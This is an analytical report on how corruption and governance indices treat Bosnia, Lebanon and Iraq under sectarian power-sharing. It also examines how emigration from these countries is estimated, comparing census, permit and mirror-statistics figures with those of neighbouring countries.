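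V-Dem deals with a different problem, which is that one expert's "some corruption" may be another's "a lot". Its model estimates a separate set of cut-off points $\tau$ and a reliability $\beta$ for each expert $r$. The probability that the expert chooses category $k$ or lower is

$$\Phi(\tau_{rk}-\beta_r z_{ct}),$$

where $z$ is the quality that the experts are trying to judge and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Experts who rate several countries help to tie the national scales together. Anyone who puts V-Dem's intervals beside the WGI's should widen them by about two thirds first, because they cover only 68 percent.

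### The three countries and their neighbours

The CPI runs from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean), and scores from 2012 onwards can be compared across years. The table compares each of the three countries with neighbours that have no similar power-sharing.

| Country | 2012 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bosnia** | 42 | 33 | −9 |
| Serbia | 39 | 35 | −4 |
| Albania | 33 | 42 | +9 |
| **Lebanon** | 30 | 22 | −8 |
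| Jordan | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Syria | 26 | 12 | −14 |
| **Iraq** | 18 | 26 | +8 |
| Kuwait | 44 | 46 | +2 |
| Iran | 28 | 23 | −5 |

Standard errors vary by country, but 2.5 points is fairly typical, which gives an interval of about four points either way. On that assumption, Bosnia's true score in 2024 was between 29 and 37, Lebanon's between 18 and 26, and Iraq's between 22 and 30. The scores of Bosnia and Serbia are then too close to tell apart, as are those of Iraq and Iran. The 27-point gap between Lebanon and Jordan is far larger than any plausible error.

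How a country's governance scores look depends heavily on which neighbour it is compared with. Iraq looks bad beside Kuwait and good beside Syria, which has also had a civil war. Jordan and Kuwait are monarchies that have avoided civil war for decades, so their lead over Lebanon and Iraq reflects much more than the absence of sectarian power-sharing.

The changes since 2012 are more interesting, because all three settlements stayed in place throughout. Bosnia's and Lebanon's scores fell and Iraq's rose, each by more than the roughly six points needed for a significant change. If frozen power-sharing steadily made corruption worse, Iraq's score should have fallen too, although it started very low and perhaps had little further to fall.

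Albania provides the strongest evidence that frozen power-sharing has harmed governance in Bosnia. Albania's score was nine points below Bosnia's in 2012 and nine points above it in 2024. In 2016 Albania's parliament unanimously amended the constitution to overhaul the courts, and the country then set up a special anti-corruption prosecutor and court. A reform on that scale would have been very hard to pass in Bosnia. But Serbia amended its constitution in 2022 to change how it appoints judges, and its score has fallen since. Being able to change the rules seems to help only when those in power want cleaner government, or when outsiders push them hard enough, as the EU and the United States did in Albania.

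The WGI show a similar pattern for the quality of administration. In the last editions before the 2025 revision, Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq were roughly one point below the world average on government effectiveness, while Serbia and Jordan were close to it. A one-point gap is large enough to be significant, unlike the differences among Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq.

### Scores that already include the deadlock

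Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Lebanon* (2026) gives the country 4 out of 10 for its elected representatives' effective power to govern. It attributes the score to long presidential vacancies and to vetoes that delay the formation of governments. Because vetoes already lower the score, a finding that countries with strong vetoes do badly on this question mostly reflects the scoring method.

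The same problem is harder to see in the World Bank's WGI. The BTI's section on political participation, which includes a question on effective power to govern, feeds into the WGI's score for voice and accountability. The BTI's marks for policy coordination and "steering capability" (a government's ability to set priorities and carry them out) feed into the score for government effectiveness. A deadlocked country's low score for government effectiveness may therefore partly reflect an expert's opinion that the country is deadlocked.

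Jiang and colleagues re-estimated the WGI 35 times, leaving out one source each time, and the results correlated with the full version at 0.96 or above. This suggests that no single source has much effect on the global pattern, but a correlation across some 200 countries can hide a sizeable shift in two or three of them. Leaving out one source at a time also wouldn't show whether experts at the Economist Intelligence Unit and S&P Global mark Lebanon down for the same reason.

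War also affects the scores. Lebanon received 2 out of 10 for basic administration in the BTI. The accompanying text mentions corruption and regional inequality, but it also cites more than $8.5 billion of damage from the war between Hezbollah and Israel and a financial crisis among the worst since the 1850s. Survey questions about results rather than politics, such as whether a household paid a bribe or whether people are satisfied with their roads and schools, are better for testing the effect of vetoes. The answers still depend on war and income, but no rater has lowered them because coalition negotiations took a long time.

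### Did Lebanon's scores fall because Syria left?

In a chart heading in its 2015 diagnostic, the World Bank says that Lebanon's governance indicators had "tumbled" since 2005/2006. It links the fall to the stronger vetoes that followed the Syrian withdrawal. Before it withdrew, Syria could probably overrule the sects, since Bertelsmann Stiftung says that nothing happened in postwar politics without clearance from Damascus.

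Hariri's assassination, Syria's withdrawal, the war with Israel and the walkout of ministers all fell within two years, and more assassinations and bombings followed until early 2008. The Worldwide Governance Indicators have only one score a year, and a source's last value is carried over when it has published nothing new, so they cannot separate the effects of events a few months apart.

Comparing the falls across dimensions is more helpful. In the old series, political stability fell by roughly a full point between 2004 and 2007, a clearly significant decline. Government effectiveness and control of corruption fell by around half a point or less, which is borderline at best. We would expect this pattern if violence caused most of the decline, whereas stronger vetoes should have hurt effectiveness at least as much as stability.

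Even the smaller fall in effectiveness partly reflects the war. The current effectiveness measure includes S&P Global's rating for infrastructure disruption and a rating of security services by Crisis24, a risk consultancy, so bombed bridges can lower a government's score. The mix of sources also changed at an awkward time, as the WGI added two household surveys, the Gallup World Poll and the Arab Barometer, in 2006. If Lebanese households were gloomier than the experts, the score would have dropped even if the government performed no differently.

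The strongest evidence for the World Bank's reading is that the scores stayed low. Lebanon had more than two fairly calm years after the Doha agreement in May 2008, and a decline caused only by bombs and a one-month war should have reversed in that time. Georgia's effectiveness score, by comparison, kept rising after its short war with Russia in August 2008. But that war did less damage, and Georgia's government was in the middle of a successful campaign against petty bribery. Lebanon's scores from 2011 onward are hard to use for this purpose because of the war in Syria.

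A third explanation is that the main change after 2005 was in the power of an armed party, Hezbollah. Bertelsmann Stiftung dates the party's turn towards domestic politics to these years and says the 2008 fighting in Beirut made it clear that the state could not restrain it. The constitution's vetoes were the same before and after Syria left, but Hezbollah could back its own with force. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024. If effectiveness recovers while the sectarian rules stay the same, Hezbollah's weapons probably mattered more than the rules. The war that began in March 2026 will delay any answer.

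Violence probably explains most of the fall in political stability. Stronger vetoes may well explain part of the smaller and more persistent decline in effectiveness, but the twelve years without a budget are better evidence for that than these scores. To improve the test, a researcher could take the WGI's public source files, keep only the sources that cover Lebanon in both 2004 and 2010, drop the questions about security and infrastructure, and check how much of the decline remains.

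### Shared opinions and changed methods

The World Bank leaves the CPI out of the WGI because the CPI compiles other organisations' data, but the two still overlap heavily. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* lists the BTI, the Economist Intelligence Unit and S&P Global among the CPI's sources, and all three also feed the WGI. If a study finds more corruption under power-sharing on both indicators, the two results should count as one finding because they partly reflect the same opinions.

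Overlap inside one indicator makes the margins of error too narrow. The model behind the WGI assumes that the sources make independent mistakes, but experts read the same newspapers and sometimes each other. If any two sources' errors have a correlation $\rho$, then $K$ sources carry only as much information as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With nine sources and a correlation of 0.3, that is fewer than three. In the earlier example, the margin would grow from 0.38 to 0.65. The weighting can make this worse, because sources that agree with one another receive more weight, whether they agree because they are accurate or because they share a prejudice. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, the last account of the old method, list correlated errors among three key issues for the WGI. The World Bank now excludes assessments that openly draw on other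 sources in its list, but it concedes that expert judgements may still overlap.

A change in method can shift a country's score substantially even when nothing in the country has changed. Bosnia scored 3.2 on the CPI in 2011, when the scale ran from 0 to 10, and 42 in 2012, when it ran from 0 to 100. Multiplying the 2011 score by ten gives a rise of ten points in one year, more than Bosnia's whole decline since. Almost all of that rise must come from the new method.

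Readers can make the same mistake with the revised WGI. The old version fixed the world average at zero every year, so a country's score could fall only relative to others. The new version lets the average move and uses a scale from 0 to 100. It also drops 27 political questions, three of them on international conflict. Some of the fall in Lebanon's old stability score in 2006 may have reflected tension with Israel that the new score leaves out. The World Bank has recalculated the scores for every year back to 1996, so researchers can avoid this problem by taking all years from one edition. The new scores are also unsafe to compare across dimensions. The world average is in the low to mid 60s for political stability but at or slightly below 50 for control of corruption, so a score of 50 is poor for stability but about average for control of corruption.

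### What cross-country studies have found

*Profits from Peace* (2017), by the political scientists Felix Haass and Martin Ottmann, is the best-known study of corruption after peace deals. It compares countries emerging from civil war and finds more corruption where former rebels shared power with the government, especially where natural resources provided easy revenue. Haass and Ottmann argue that leaders on both sides use state resources to reward the followers whose support they need. Leenders's account of Lebanon fits this argument, and Iraq's oil makes the same pattern likely there.

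The design limits what we can conclude about Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq in two ways. First, power-sharing tends to follow a stalemate, so the governments may already have been weak and corrupt. Second, many of these arrangements last only a few years, until the first elections. An increase in corruption during a transition does not show whether the effects would be better or worse if the same rules stayed in place for thirty years.

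Perception data add a bias that more countries cannot remove. Suppose experts believe that power-sharing breeds corruption and mark such countries down by an amount $b$. Then

$$\text{estimated effect}=\text{true effect}+b,$$

however large the sample. Small effects are also hard to detect. Take 25 countries with power-sharing and 25 without, and let scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference is $0.6\sqrt{2/25}$, or 0.17, so the effect has to be about a third of a point on the WGI scale to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Following each country for ten years adds less information than it seems to, since the scores barely move.

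Pippa Norris reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Driving Democracy* (2008), which covers nearly all the world's countries from the early 1970s. She found stronger democracy in countries with proportional elections, parliamentary government, federalism and a free press. This is little help in judging Dayton or muhasasa, because her definition of power-sharing includes Sweden and the Netherlands, which don't reserve posts for ethnic groups, and her main outcome is democracy rather than clean or competent government. The free press finding is also partly circular, because several democracy indices include press freedom in their scores.

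*Safeguarding Democracy*, by Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm (2017), separates institutions that Norris treats together. Using data from 1975 to 2015, it finds that guaranteed inclusion, such as ethnic quotas, helps democracies survive only after a conflict. Federalism and similar arrangements make postwar democracies less stable. Limits on those in power, above all independent courts, help democracies survive whether or not there has been a conflict. Bosnia has both quotas and strong regional governments, so the average effect of "power-sharing" would be a poor guide to Bosnia even if researchers agreed on it. Survival is also a weak test, because a democracy can survive for decades while its ministries get worse.

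Haass and Ottmann's later article, *Rebels, Revenue and Redistribution* (2021), uses satellite images of lights at night, which experts' views of power-sharing cannot influence. It studies African countries after civil wars, and compares the home regions of ethnic groups whose rebels joined the government with other regions, before and after the rebels joined. The represented regions became brighter than the others. This is good evidence that leaders use shared power to direct resources to their own people. But more light in one region could mean favouritism or overdue investment in a place that earlier governments had neglected, and the comparison does not show whether the country as a whole gained or lost.

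## Counting the people who left

Whether someone has left a country is a simpler question than whether it is well governed, but none of the three states keeps a usable record of who leaves. Bosnia has probably lost a little under half a million people since 2013, about seven in ten of them through emigration. Lebanon lost nearly 200,000 of its citizens between 2018 and 2021. Iraq has good figures for some episodes but no reliable total.

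### When a count can change who governs

Lebanon held its last census in 1932, under French rule, and the National Pact's ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim ones was based on the result. The political scientist Rania Maktabi showed in 1999 that the census produced a clear Christian majority only because it included emigrants. Christians were about half of the residents, but the authorities also counted roughly 250,000 people who had gone abroad, most of them Christian. Since the Taif Agreement, Christians have held half the seats regardless of their share of the population. They are now a little over a third of registered voters, so their leaders have good reason to avoid a new count.

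Iraq held a census in November 2024, the first to cover the whole country since 1987. The 1997 census left out the three provinces under Kurdish control. Later governments postponed the count several times, mainly because of Kirkuk, an oil-rich province that both Baghdad and the Kurdistan Region claim. The Region's share of the federal budget also depends on its share of the population. The 2024 census went ahead after the government dropped the questions on ethnicity and sect. It found about 46.1 million people, compared with 16.3 million in 1987. Because the population grew by 2.8 percent a year, even heavy emigration would hardly show in the total.

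Bosnia's last census was in 2013, and the results came out only in 2016 because statisticians from the two entities disagreed about who counted as a resident. Republika Srpska still rejects the results because, it says, they include people who live abroad. Both entities' constitutions tie each people's share of public posts to the 1991 census, taken before the wartime expulsions. The Sarajevo newspaper Avaz notes that the neighbouring countries all held a census between 2020 and 2024. A new census in Bosnia would show how many people each community has lost, which may be one reason it has not happened.

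### Stocks, flows and mirror statistics

A country's population changes for two reasons, which it helps to keep apart from the start:

$$P_t-P_0=(B-D)+(I-E).$$

The first bracket is natural change (births minus deaths), and the second is net migration (arrivals minus departures). A country can shrink without anyone leaving if deaths exceed births.

The number of emigrants living abroad on a given date is a stock, and the number who leave in a year is a flow. News reports often confuse the two. The Bosnian Ministry of Security's *Migration Profile Bosnia and Herzegovina for 2024* (2025) gives the government's estimate that 2.2 million people of Bosnian origin live abroad. That stock includes people who left decades ago and descendants who have never lived in Bosnia. The number born in Bosnia is 1,790,597, across 54 countries.

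Bosnia's own record of emigration is nearly useless. Only 2,391 people deregistered to move abroad in 2024, and the Ministry concedes that the trend can't be judged from this figure. People who leave gain little by reporting it. The Agency for Statistics of Bosnia and Herzegovina has figures by age and sex for moves within the country, but not for emigrants. Women made 59 percent of the 29,637 internal moves it recorded in 2025, and people aged 20 to 39 made 44 percent.

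Researchers therefore use mirror statistics, which count a country's emigrants from the records of the countries that receive them. A newcomer to Austria or Germany usually has to register to work, rent a flat or send a child to school, so those countries' records include people whose departure Bosnia's registers miss. For each year, researchers add up the Bosnians who arrived in each host country and subtract those who went back.

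The host countries' records also have problems. Germany had 221,720 residents born in Bosnia in 2020 according to the UN, and 333,000 in 2021 according to the German statistical office. Counts by citizenship can be far lower than counts by birthplace. Sweden has 60,819 residents born in Bosnia but only 6,038 who hold Bosnian citizenship alone, because most of the refugees of the 1990s have become Swedish citizens. The Ministry's total combines figures from as early as 2013 with others from 2024, and it lists Belgium twice.

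### How Bosnia lost half a million people

In 2025 Bosnia had 24,105 births and 35,801 deaths, according to official figures in Avaz, so natural loss was 11,696. The demographer Aleksandar Čavić gives the longer record in Federalna's *Demografski alarm u BiH* (2026). He puts natural loss from 2013 to the middle of 2026 at more than 143,000, and net emigration at 25,000 a year or more. Over 13 years that makes

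$$143{,}000+13\times 25{,}000=468{,}000,$$

or 480,500 over thirteen and a half years. Čavić rounds this up to about half a million. It is between 13 and 14 percent of the 3,531,159 people in the 2013 census.

The figure for natural loss is fairly credible. Bosnia's official population fell by about 64,000 between 2013 and 2020, nearly all of it through natural loss, since the official data hardly record emigration. Adding about 32,000 for 2023–2025 and 6,000 for half of 2026 gives 102,000. That leaves about 41,000 for 2021 and 2022, which is plausible for two years with heavy deaths from Covid-19. But Čavić has been inconsistent. According to *Unsustainable system* (Ćubela Savić, 2023), he gave natural loss as about 100,000 in March 2023. He gave Avaz the same figure for the end of 2024, which looks too low.

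The figure of 25,000 emigrants a year matters more and is less certain. It comes from *The Effects of Population Changes on the Provision of Public Services* (Hadžić, Kučera and colleagues, 2022), which used the records of most EU countries, Switzerland, Norway and a few others to estimate that about 200,000 people emigrated in the eight years from 2013 to 2020. The paper's summary adds this loss to the official fall of 64,000, but its main text says that the country lost "up to" 200,000 people. The summary is probably right, because the paper puts the loss at more than 7 percent of the population, and the two figures together come to 7.5 percent, while 200,000 alone is less than 6 percent.

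Čavić also relies on Eurostat's data on arrivals in EU countries, so his estimate is not independent confirmation. Applying the same average to 2021–2026 is an extrapolation, and a single policy decision abroad could make it wrong. In 2024, for example, Germany doubled its yearly quota of work approvals for the Western Balkans to 50,000.

The number of Bosnian-born people living abroad offers a rough cross-check. Net emigration over a period is the change in that number plus the deaths among them. In 18 host countries for which the Ministry gives a series, the number rose from about 970,000 in 2010 to 1,126,000 in 2020. If about 1 percent of them died each year, deaths came to roughly 105,000. Net emigration was then about 261,000 in ten years, or 26,000 a year. The close agreement is partly luck, since the series leaves out Croatia and the United States, and Italy's figure nearly triples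 between 2015 and 2020, which looks like a change of source.

Subtracting the population loss from the 2013 census count leaves about 3.06 million residents. That is about a tenth fewer than the official GDP figures imply, so those figures probably understate Bosnia's income per head.

### Why 400,000 permits are not 400,000 emigrants

The demographic analyst Adnan Fehratbegović told Avaz that EU countries have issued about 400,000 residence permits to Bosnians since 2016, each for six months or more. He considered this a strong indication of emigration, though not an exact count, because anyone who leaves for six years is likely to stay away. But the figure includes permits for as little as six months, which are much weaker evidence that someone has left for good.

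One person can account for several permits. Eurostat counts a new permit as a first permit if at least six months have passed since the last one expired, so a builder who works in Slovenia every other year can appear repeatedly. A student who moves from Austria to Germany may be counted twice. A baby born in Vienna to Bosnian parents may need a first permit without ever having lived in Bosnia. Permits also stay in the total after their holders go home.

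Permit counts also miss many people. Most Bosnian Croats can get a Croatian passport, which lets them live anywhere in the EU without a permit. People who move to Serbia, Switzerland or the United States do not appear in EU data.

At 25,000 a year, net emigration from 2016 to 2025 totals 250,000. At least 150,000 of the 400,000 permits would then have gone to people who returned, renewed after a gap, moved on or were born abroad. The true number must be higher, since some of the 250,000 never needed a permit. This is quite possible because the country's workers go back and forth so often.

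### War refugees and later leavers

Bosnia had about 4.38 million people in 1991 and 3.53 million in 2013. Roughly 100,000 died in the war, and most of the other 750,000 or so were refugees who never came back. Anyone who uses the fall in population since 1991 to measure the effects of the Dayton agreement, which ended the war, is therefore also counting the effects of the war itself.

The Ministry's figures for the same 18 countries give a rough idea of the timing.

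| Year | Bosnian-born residents in 18 host countries | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 456,000 | |
| 2000 | 926,000 | +470,000 |
| 2010 | 970,000 | +43,000 |
| 2020 | 1,126,000 | +156,000 |

Serbia alone accounts for more than 70 percent of the rise in the 1990s. But the early figures are poor. Sweden supposedly had 40,488 Bosnian-born residents in 1990, before the refugees arrived, so its figure probably includes people from elsewhere in Yugoslavia. Germany took in around 350,000 Bosnian refugees, most of whom had left by 2000, but its figure for 1995 is only 129,718.

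The increase after 2010 is the part that could reflect life under a frozen settlement. It is still partly connected to the war, because people often move to where they have relatives, and some Bosnians had relatives who had fled to Vienna and Stuttgart. Refugee counts don't reliably separate people who fled the war from those who left later. Only 19,175 Bosnians still held refugee status in 2024, because most of the others had become citizens or residents of their new countries.

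There is little data on the ages of the people who left. The best direct evidence covers a small group, the 1,634 people who gave up Bosnian citizenship in 2024, mostly to become Austrian or Slovenian. In this group, 57 percent were aged 18 to 35. The share of Bosnians under 20 fell from 22.4 percent in 2012 to 19.3 percent in 2020, but low birth rates explain much of the decline.

The education level of those who left is even harder to measure. The number of undergraduates in Bosnia fell from 79,914 to 68,694 in the five years to 2024/25, and UNESCO counted 14,827 Bosnians studying abroad in 2022, but neither figure measures how many graduates have left. There are also fewer young people than before, and Čavić points out that a larger share of them now go to university, so the fall in enrolment understates the fall in their number.

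### From half in 50 years to 70 percent in 30

In December 2020 Radio Slobodna Evropa's *BiH će u narednih 50 godina izgubiti polovinu stanovništva* reported that Bosnia would lose half its population in 50 years. The claim came from the United Nations Population Fund, which predicted in a statement that day that the population would fall by over 50 percent by 2070 (UNFPA 2020). The Serbian think tank SeConS wrote the underlying report, UNFPA's *Population Situation Analysis in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2020). N1 (2020) credits the projections to a team from Charles University in Prague. Hadžić and colleagues, who used the same university's software, published a full forecast two years later.

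Other projections circulate in the Bosnian press. Oslobođenje's *BiH prijeti demografski slom, procijenjeno je koliko će nas biti 2054. godine* (2026) gives the UN's medium scenario. Sarajevo Times' *Statistics show that Bosnia and Herzegovina will soon have less than Two* cites a European Commission study. The most alarming figure, a loss of up to 70 percent in three decades, appeared in Avaz, which took it from N1 and named no study.

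| Source | Projected population | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| UN medium scenario, in Oslobođenje | 2.36 million in 2054 | 26% in 30 years |
| Hadžić and colleagues, medium variant | 2.30 million in 2050 | 34% in 30 years |
| European Commission, in Sarajevo Times | 1.7 million in 2060 | About half in 45 years |
| Hadžić and colleagues, medium variant | 1.56 million in 2070 (range 1.27–1.81) | 55% in 50 years |
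| Unnamed source, in Avaz | None given | 70% in 30 years |

The 70 percent figure is very hard to believe. To lose that much in 30 years, a population has to shrink by 3.9 percent a year. Bosnia now loses about 37,000 people a year, or 1.2 percent. If that rate continued for 30 years, the population would be

$$(1-0.012)^{30}\approx 0.70$$

of what it is today. Somebody may have confused the share that would remain with the share that would be lost. The same article also says that about 70 percent of young people are thinking of leaving, which could be another source of the mix-up. Without the original study, both explanations are guesses.

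The claim that Bosnia will lose half its population in 50 years is much more reasonable, since today's rate of decline would remove 45 percent in that time. UNFPA's representative in Bosnia, John Mosoti, wrote that the population would fall below 1.6 million "if emigration and birth rates remain unchanged", but the 2022 forecast reaches nearly the same number with changing rates. In its medium variant, net emigration falls from about 24,000 in 2021 to 7,300 in 2070, because fewer young people are left to go, and fertility rises from 1.21 to 1.48 children per woman. The forecast also starts from the official 2020 population of 3.47 million, which still includes most of the 200,000 people who had emigrated. Applying the same percentage decline to 3.27 million would give about 1.47 million in 2070.

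The UN expects a slower fall in population, probably because it assumes less emigration. GeoRank, a website that republishes UN data, gives net emigration of only 485 people in 2023 and about 7,000 in 2025. If those are accurate copies, the UN leaves out most of the migration that host countries record. *Republika Srpska Population Projections* (2020), from the Republika Srpska Institute of Statistics, has one scenario with no migration and another that counts only moves within Bosnia, so both will almost certainly overestimate the population.

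Most of the expected decline is common to the region. The UN projects that Serbia and Croatia will each lose about a fifth of their people by 2054, and Bosnia a quarter. By 2100, according to N1, it expects Bosnia and North Macedonia to lose more than half their people, with Bosnia falling by 1.8 million to 1.36 million and North Macedonia by nearly a million to 863,000. Immigration is already a partial remedy in Croatia, where 56,665 people arrived in 2025 and 37,485 left. That net gain was large enough to cover the excess of deaths over births.

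### Lebanon before and after 2019

Information International, a Beirut research company, estimates Lebanese emigration from border records, by subtracting the citizens who arrive from those who depart.

| Year | Net departures of Lebanese citizens |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 33,000 |
| 2019 | 67,000 |
| 2020 | 18,000 |
| 2021 | 78,000 |

The four-year total is about 195,000, or 5 percent of the roughly 3.9 million Lebanese a national survey found living in the country in 2018–19. That averages about 1.3 percent a year, compared with 0.8 percent in Bosnia.

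The apparent effect of Lebanon's October 2019 financial crisis on emigration depends on which years are compared. Net departures in 2021 were more than double those in 2018. But they averaged about 48,000 a year across 2020 and 2021, slightly less than the average of 50,000 across 2018 and 2019. Airport closures during the pandemic pushed many departures from 2020 into 2021, and most of the rise in 2019 may have come before the banks shut. The border data also count people on long visits abroad as having left.

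Passport numbers are an even less reliable guide to how many people left. Lebanon issued about 260,000 passports in the first eight months of 2021, up from 142,000 in the same months of 2020. Many people wanted one in case they had to leave, and some feared that the state would run out.

Figures for particular professions are more worrying, but they vary widely. In September 2021 the World Health Organization said that nearly 40 percent of Lebanon's doctors and 30 percent of its nurses had left, permanently or temporarily. The doctors' professional association later put the loss at about 3,500 of some 15,000 members, which is less than a quarter. The difference may come from doctors who work part of each month in the Gulf or Iraq and keep a practice in Beirut. The nurses' association had counted about 1,600 departures by the summer of 2021. At the American University of Beirut, around 190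 academics, about 15 percent of the teaching staff, left within a year. Their degrees and contacts made it easy to find work abroad, so the rate at the public Lebanese University was probably lower.

Lebanon was losing educated people long before the crisis. In 2015 the World Bank described a significant "brain drain". The economists Frédéric Docquier and Abdeslam Marfouk estimated that nearly two in five Lebanese-born graduates were living in rich countries in 2000. Many of them had fled the civil war, and some had gone abroad as children and studied there. The yearly border counts don't record education, so they don't show whether those who left after 2019 were better educated than those who left before.

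### Iraq's war years and calmer years

The largest departure from Iraq since 2003 came during the sectarian war of 2006–2008. The UN refugee agency estimated that about two million Iraqis were living abroad, most of them in Syria and Jordan, but only about 300,000 had registered with it. In Jordan, a 2007 household survey by the Norwegian research institute Fafo indicated that there were about 161,000 Iraqis. The published estimate, which also drew on government data and mobile phone subscriptions, was 450,000 to 500,000. The survey may have missed refugees without papers, who had reason to avoid interviewers, but governments seeking aid also had an incentive to prefer a high number.

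The second wave followed Islamic State's advance in 2014. About six million people fled their homes, but most stayed inside Iraq. Iraqis filed around 250,000 first-time asylum applications in the EU in 2015 and 2016. From 2018 to 2021, after Islamic State's defeat, they filed between about 15,000 and 40,000 a year.

The drop gives a rough idea of how many people had been fleeing war, but people left for mixed reasons in both periods. Many who reached Europe in 2015 came from Baghdad or the south, which Islamic State never held, and left because the route through Greece had suddenly become cheap. Some who left after 2018 were Yazidis, a religious minority that Islamic State had tried to destroy, who had spent years in camps.

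The clearest case of people leaving in calmer times is probably the Iraqis who flew to Belarus in 2021 and tried to cross into Poland. Most came from the Kurdistan Region, which had seen no major fighting for several years. They left when Belarus made visas easy to get. Iraq later flew about 4,000 of them home, but a count of departures would have included those 4,000 as emigrants.

Even 40,000 asylum seekers a year is only about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, an eighth of Bosnia's emigration rate. Iraqis also move to Turkey, the Gulf and elsewhere, so the true rate is higher. But a low rate is weak evidence that Iraqis are content, because they find it much harder than Bosnians to get a visa for Europe.

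The best-known figure on the education of those who left comes from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which reported that about 20,000 of the 34,000 doctors registered in Iraq before the invasion had left by the late 2000s. Militias and kidnappers were targeting doctors at the time, and some of those who fled have since returned, so most of that loss was due to the war. For the calmer years, Eurostat publishes the age and sex of asylum seekers but not their education.

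## Why people leave and what their leaving costs

Frozen power-sharing probably explains only a small part of Bosnia's emigration, because neighbours with very different constitutions have lost people at similar rates. The best-known estimate of this emigration's cost to Bosnia, €1.5 billion a year, is too high because it counts much of the loss twice. A rough calculation suggests that a graduate's departure costs those who stay about €17,000 over a working life. The departure can leave them better off if the graduate would not have found a job at home.

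### The same exodus under other constitutions

The World Bank's *International mobility as a development strategy* (2024) ranks Bosnia first in Europe and Central Asia for emigrants as a share of the population. Emigration is also high elsewhere in the region. The Kalevi Sorsa Foundation (2024), a Finnish think tank, estimates that 30 to 50 percent of the people of Albania, Bosnia and North Macedonia have moved abroad in recent decades. The news site Haber.ba puts the share at 43.6 percent for Albania, 29.3 percent for North Macedonia, 21.3 percent for Croatia and about 14 percent for Serbia, but cites no source.

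These totals include people who left before or during the war, so yearly losses since about 2012 are a better test of Dayton's effect.

| Country | Net emigration a year | Share of population | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 18,200–25,000 | 0.5–0.8% | 2013–20 |
| Albania | 25,400 | 0.9% | 2012–16 |
| Kosovo | 24,000 | 1.3% | 2015–19 |
| Montenegro | 1,700 | 0.3% | 2012–16 |
| North Macedonia | 9,800 or more | 0.5% | 2002–21 |
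| Croatia | About 32,000 | 0.8% | 2017 |

The figures for Albania, Kosovo and Montenegro, and the lower one for Bosnia, come from *The Cost of Youth Emigration in Western Balkan Countries* (2024) by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body. Except for Kosovo, its figures use data on migration to and from OECD countries. Croatia is not an OECD member, so the lower Bosnian figure misses people who moved there. The Macedonian figure is the fall in population between two censuses, divided by 19 years. Births exceeded deaths for most of that time, so the loss through emigration was probably larger, unless the earlier census included people who had already left.

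Neither Albania nor Croatia has ethnic vetoes. Albania lost people at least as fast as Bosnia, and Croatia's official statistics for 2017, four years after it joined the EU, show a loss similar to Bosnia's. Kosovo is a less useful comparison because it guarantees its minorities seats and a veto over constitutional change. Serbia seems to have lost a smaller share of its people, which might suggest that the Dayton system increased emigration from Bosnia, but Serbia is also much richer.

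Pay and access to foreign jobs explain a good deal of the emigration from Bosnia. After adjusting for prices, average wages in Bosnia are less than a third of those in Germany or Austria and 40 percent of those in Slovenia, according to the World Bank. Bosnians received just over 17,000 first residence permits in the EU in 2013 and 57,000 in 2019. Permits overstate emigration, but Dayton did not change in those six years, so it can't explain why they more than tripled. Access to jobs widened during that period, as Germany opened its labour market from 2016 to people from the Western Balkans who had a job offer, whatever their qualifications. Slovenia became one of the main destinations, although it pays less than Austria or Germany, because a labour agreement with Bosnia made its visa rules clear and predictable.

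Dayton may still help explain why so many people were ready to leave once they could. It may also lower wages, in which case a comparison that holds wages constant would hide part of its effect. But Albania's income per head is about a fifth higher than Bosnia's and Albanians still leave at a high rate, so a reform that raised Bosnian incomes by that much probably would not stop the outflow.

### Reasons for leaving

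The most detailed evidence on motives comes from *Survey on Youth Emigration in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Soldo, Spahić and Hasić, 2021). Interviewers questioned 5,001 people aged 18 to 29 face to face between January and March 2021. Of these, 2,344 (47 percent) said they had thought about leaving, temporarily or permanently, in the previous 12 months. They then picked their three main reasons from a list.

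| Reason | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of stability and perspective | 20% | 51% |
| A job that fits my qualifications | 14% | 40% |
| The only way to improve our finances | 15% | 36% |
| Better career prospects | 12% | 35% |
| A less corrupt society | 10% | 34% |
| A politically stable society without ethnic tension | 5% | 18% |
| Better public services | 2% | 12% |

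The survey did not offer the belief that the political system will never change as an option, so it cannot directly measure the effect of the freeze. The nearest option, a lack of "perspective", is also the most popular. "Perspective" is probably a literal translation of the Bosnian *perspektiva*, which means something like a future worth planning for. A person might lack that because of vetoes in Sarajevo or because the local factory has closed.

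The reasons people give for leaving depend heavily on the options they are offered. In an earlier youth survey, summarised in the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Cost of Youth Emigration from Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2021), 85 percent gave economic reasons, such as living standards, jobs or pay. In another survey, of adults of all ages, 49 percent of those who meant to leave gave economic reasons and 38 percent named general safety. More recently, Federalna reported that a survey of young people in Republika Srpska had found that distrust of institutions was the main reason for leaving, but it gave neither the sample nor the question.

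Distrust is also widespread among people who plan to stay. In the 2021 survey, would-be leavers rated their trust in public institutions at an average of 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the others averaged 2.53. Having friends or family abroad made a larger difference. Of those who did, 52 percent had thought about leaving, compared with 29 percent of those who did not. A newer UNFPA survey, reported in Večernji.ba's *Što je pokazalo veliko istraživanje o mladima, ženama, muškarcima u BiH*, found that only 8 percent of Bosnians agreed that the government supports young people and 31 percent saw good opportunities for them. Both shares were the lowest in the region, which is some evidence of a problem specific to Bosnia.

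About 15 percent of people who wanted to leave ranked corruption or political instability first, and some of the 20 percent who chose stability had politics in mind. Albania and Croatia have corruption too, so power-sharing doesn't explain all of this. A reasonable guess is that the settlement accounts for between none and a quarter of recent emigration, with the lower half of that range more likely given the neighbours' records.

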